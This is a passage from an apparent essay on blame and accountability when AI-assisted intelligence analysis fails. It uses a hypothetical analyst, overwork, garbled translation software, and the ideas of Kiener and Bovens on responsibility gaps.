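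Whether the analyst deserves blame depends on their training and workload. If the agency had explained the limit and the analyst had an hour to spare, the analyst is at fault for skipping a check they knew about. But if nobody had explained the limit and a supervisor expected 40 summaries in an eight-hour shift, or one every 12 minutes, punishing the analyst would make them a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. An inquiry should then question the supervisor and whoever designed the training.

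In a third version, the analyst does make the second search but misses the report because the translation software has garbled an unfamiliar dialect. The agency had tested the software carefully, and nobody had reason to expect that dialect in the area. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the deaths.

Maximilian Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022) whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act, such as a declaration. Signing a summary can reasonably commit an analyst to explaining it, and perhaps to apologising for it, but it cannot make blame fair if the analyst lacked the time or knowledge to catch the error.

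Even in the third version, the engineers' families could ask what the general relied on, what the analyst searched for and how the agency tested its translation software. If a forum in Bovens's sense pursued those questions, there would be no accountability gap, even though no one would be to blame for the harm.

The missing report makes those questions harder to answer. An analyst can often remember considering and rejecting an explanation, but this one never saw the journalist's report. Unless the agency kept a list of the 26 reports that the software left out, an inquiry may be unable to tell whether the analyst was careless or overworked, or the error was an accident.
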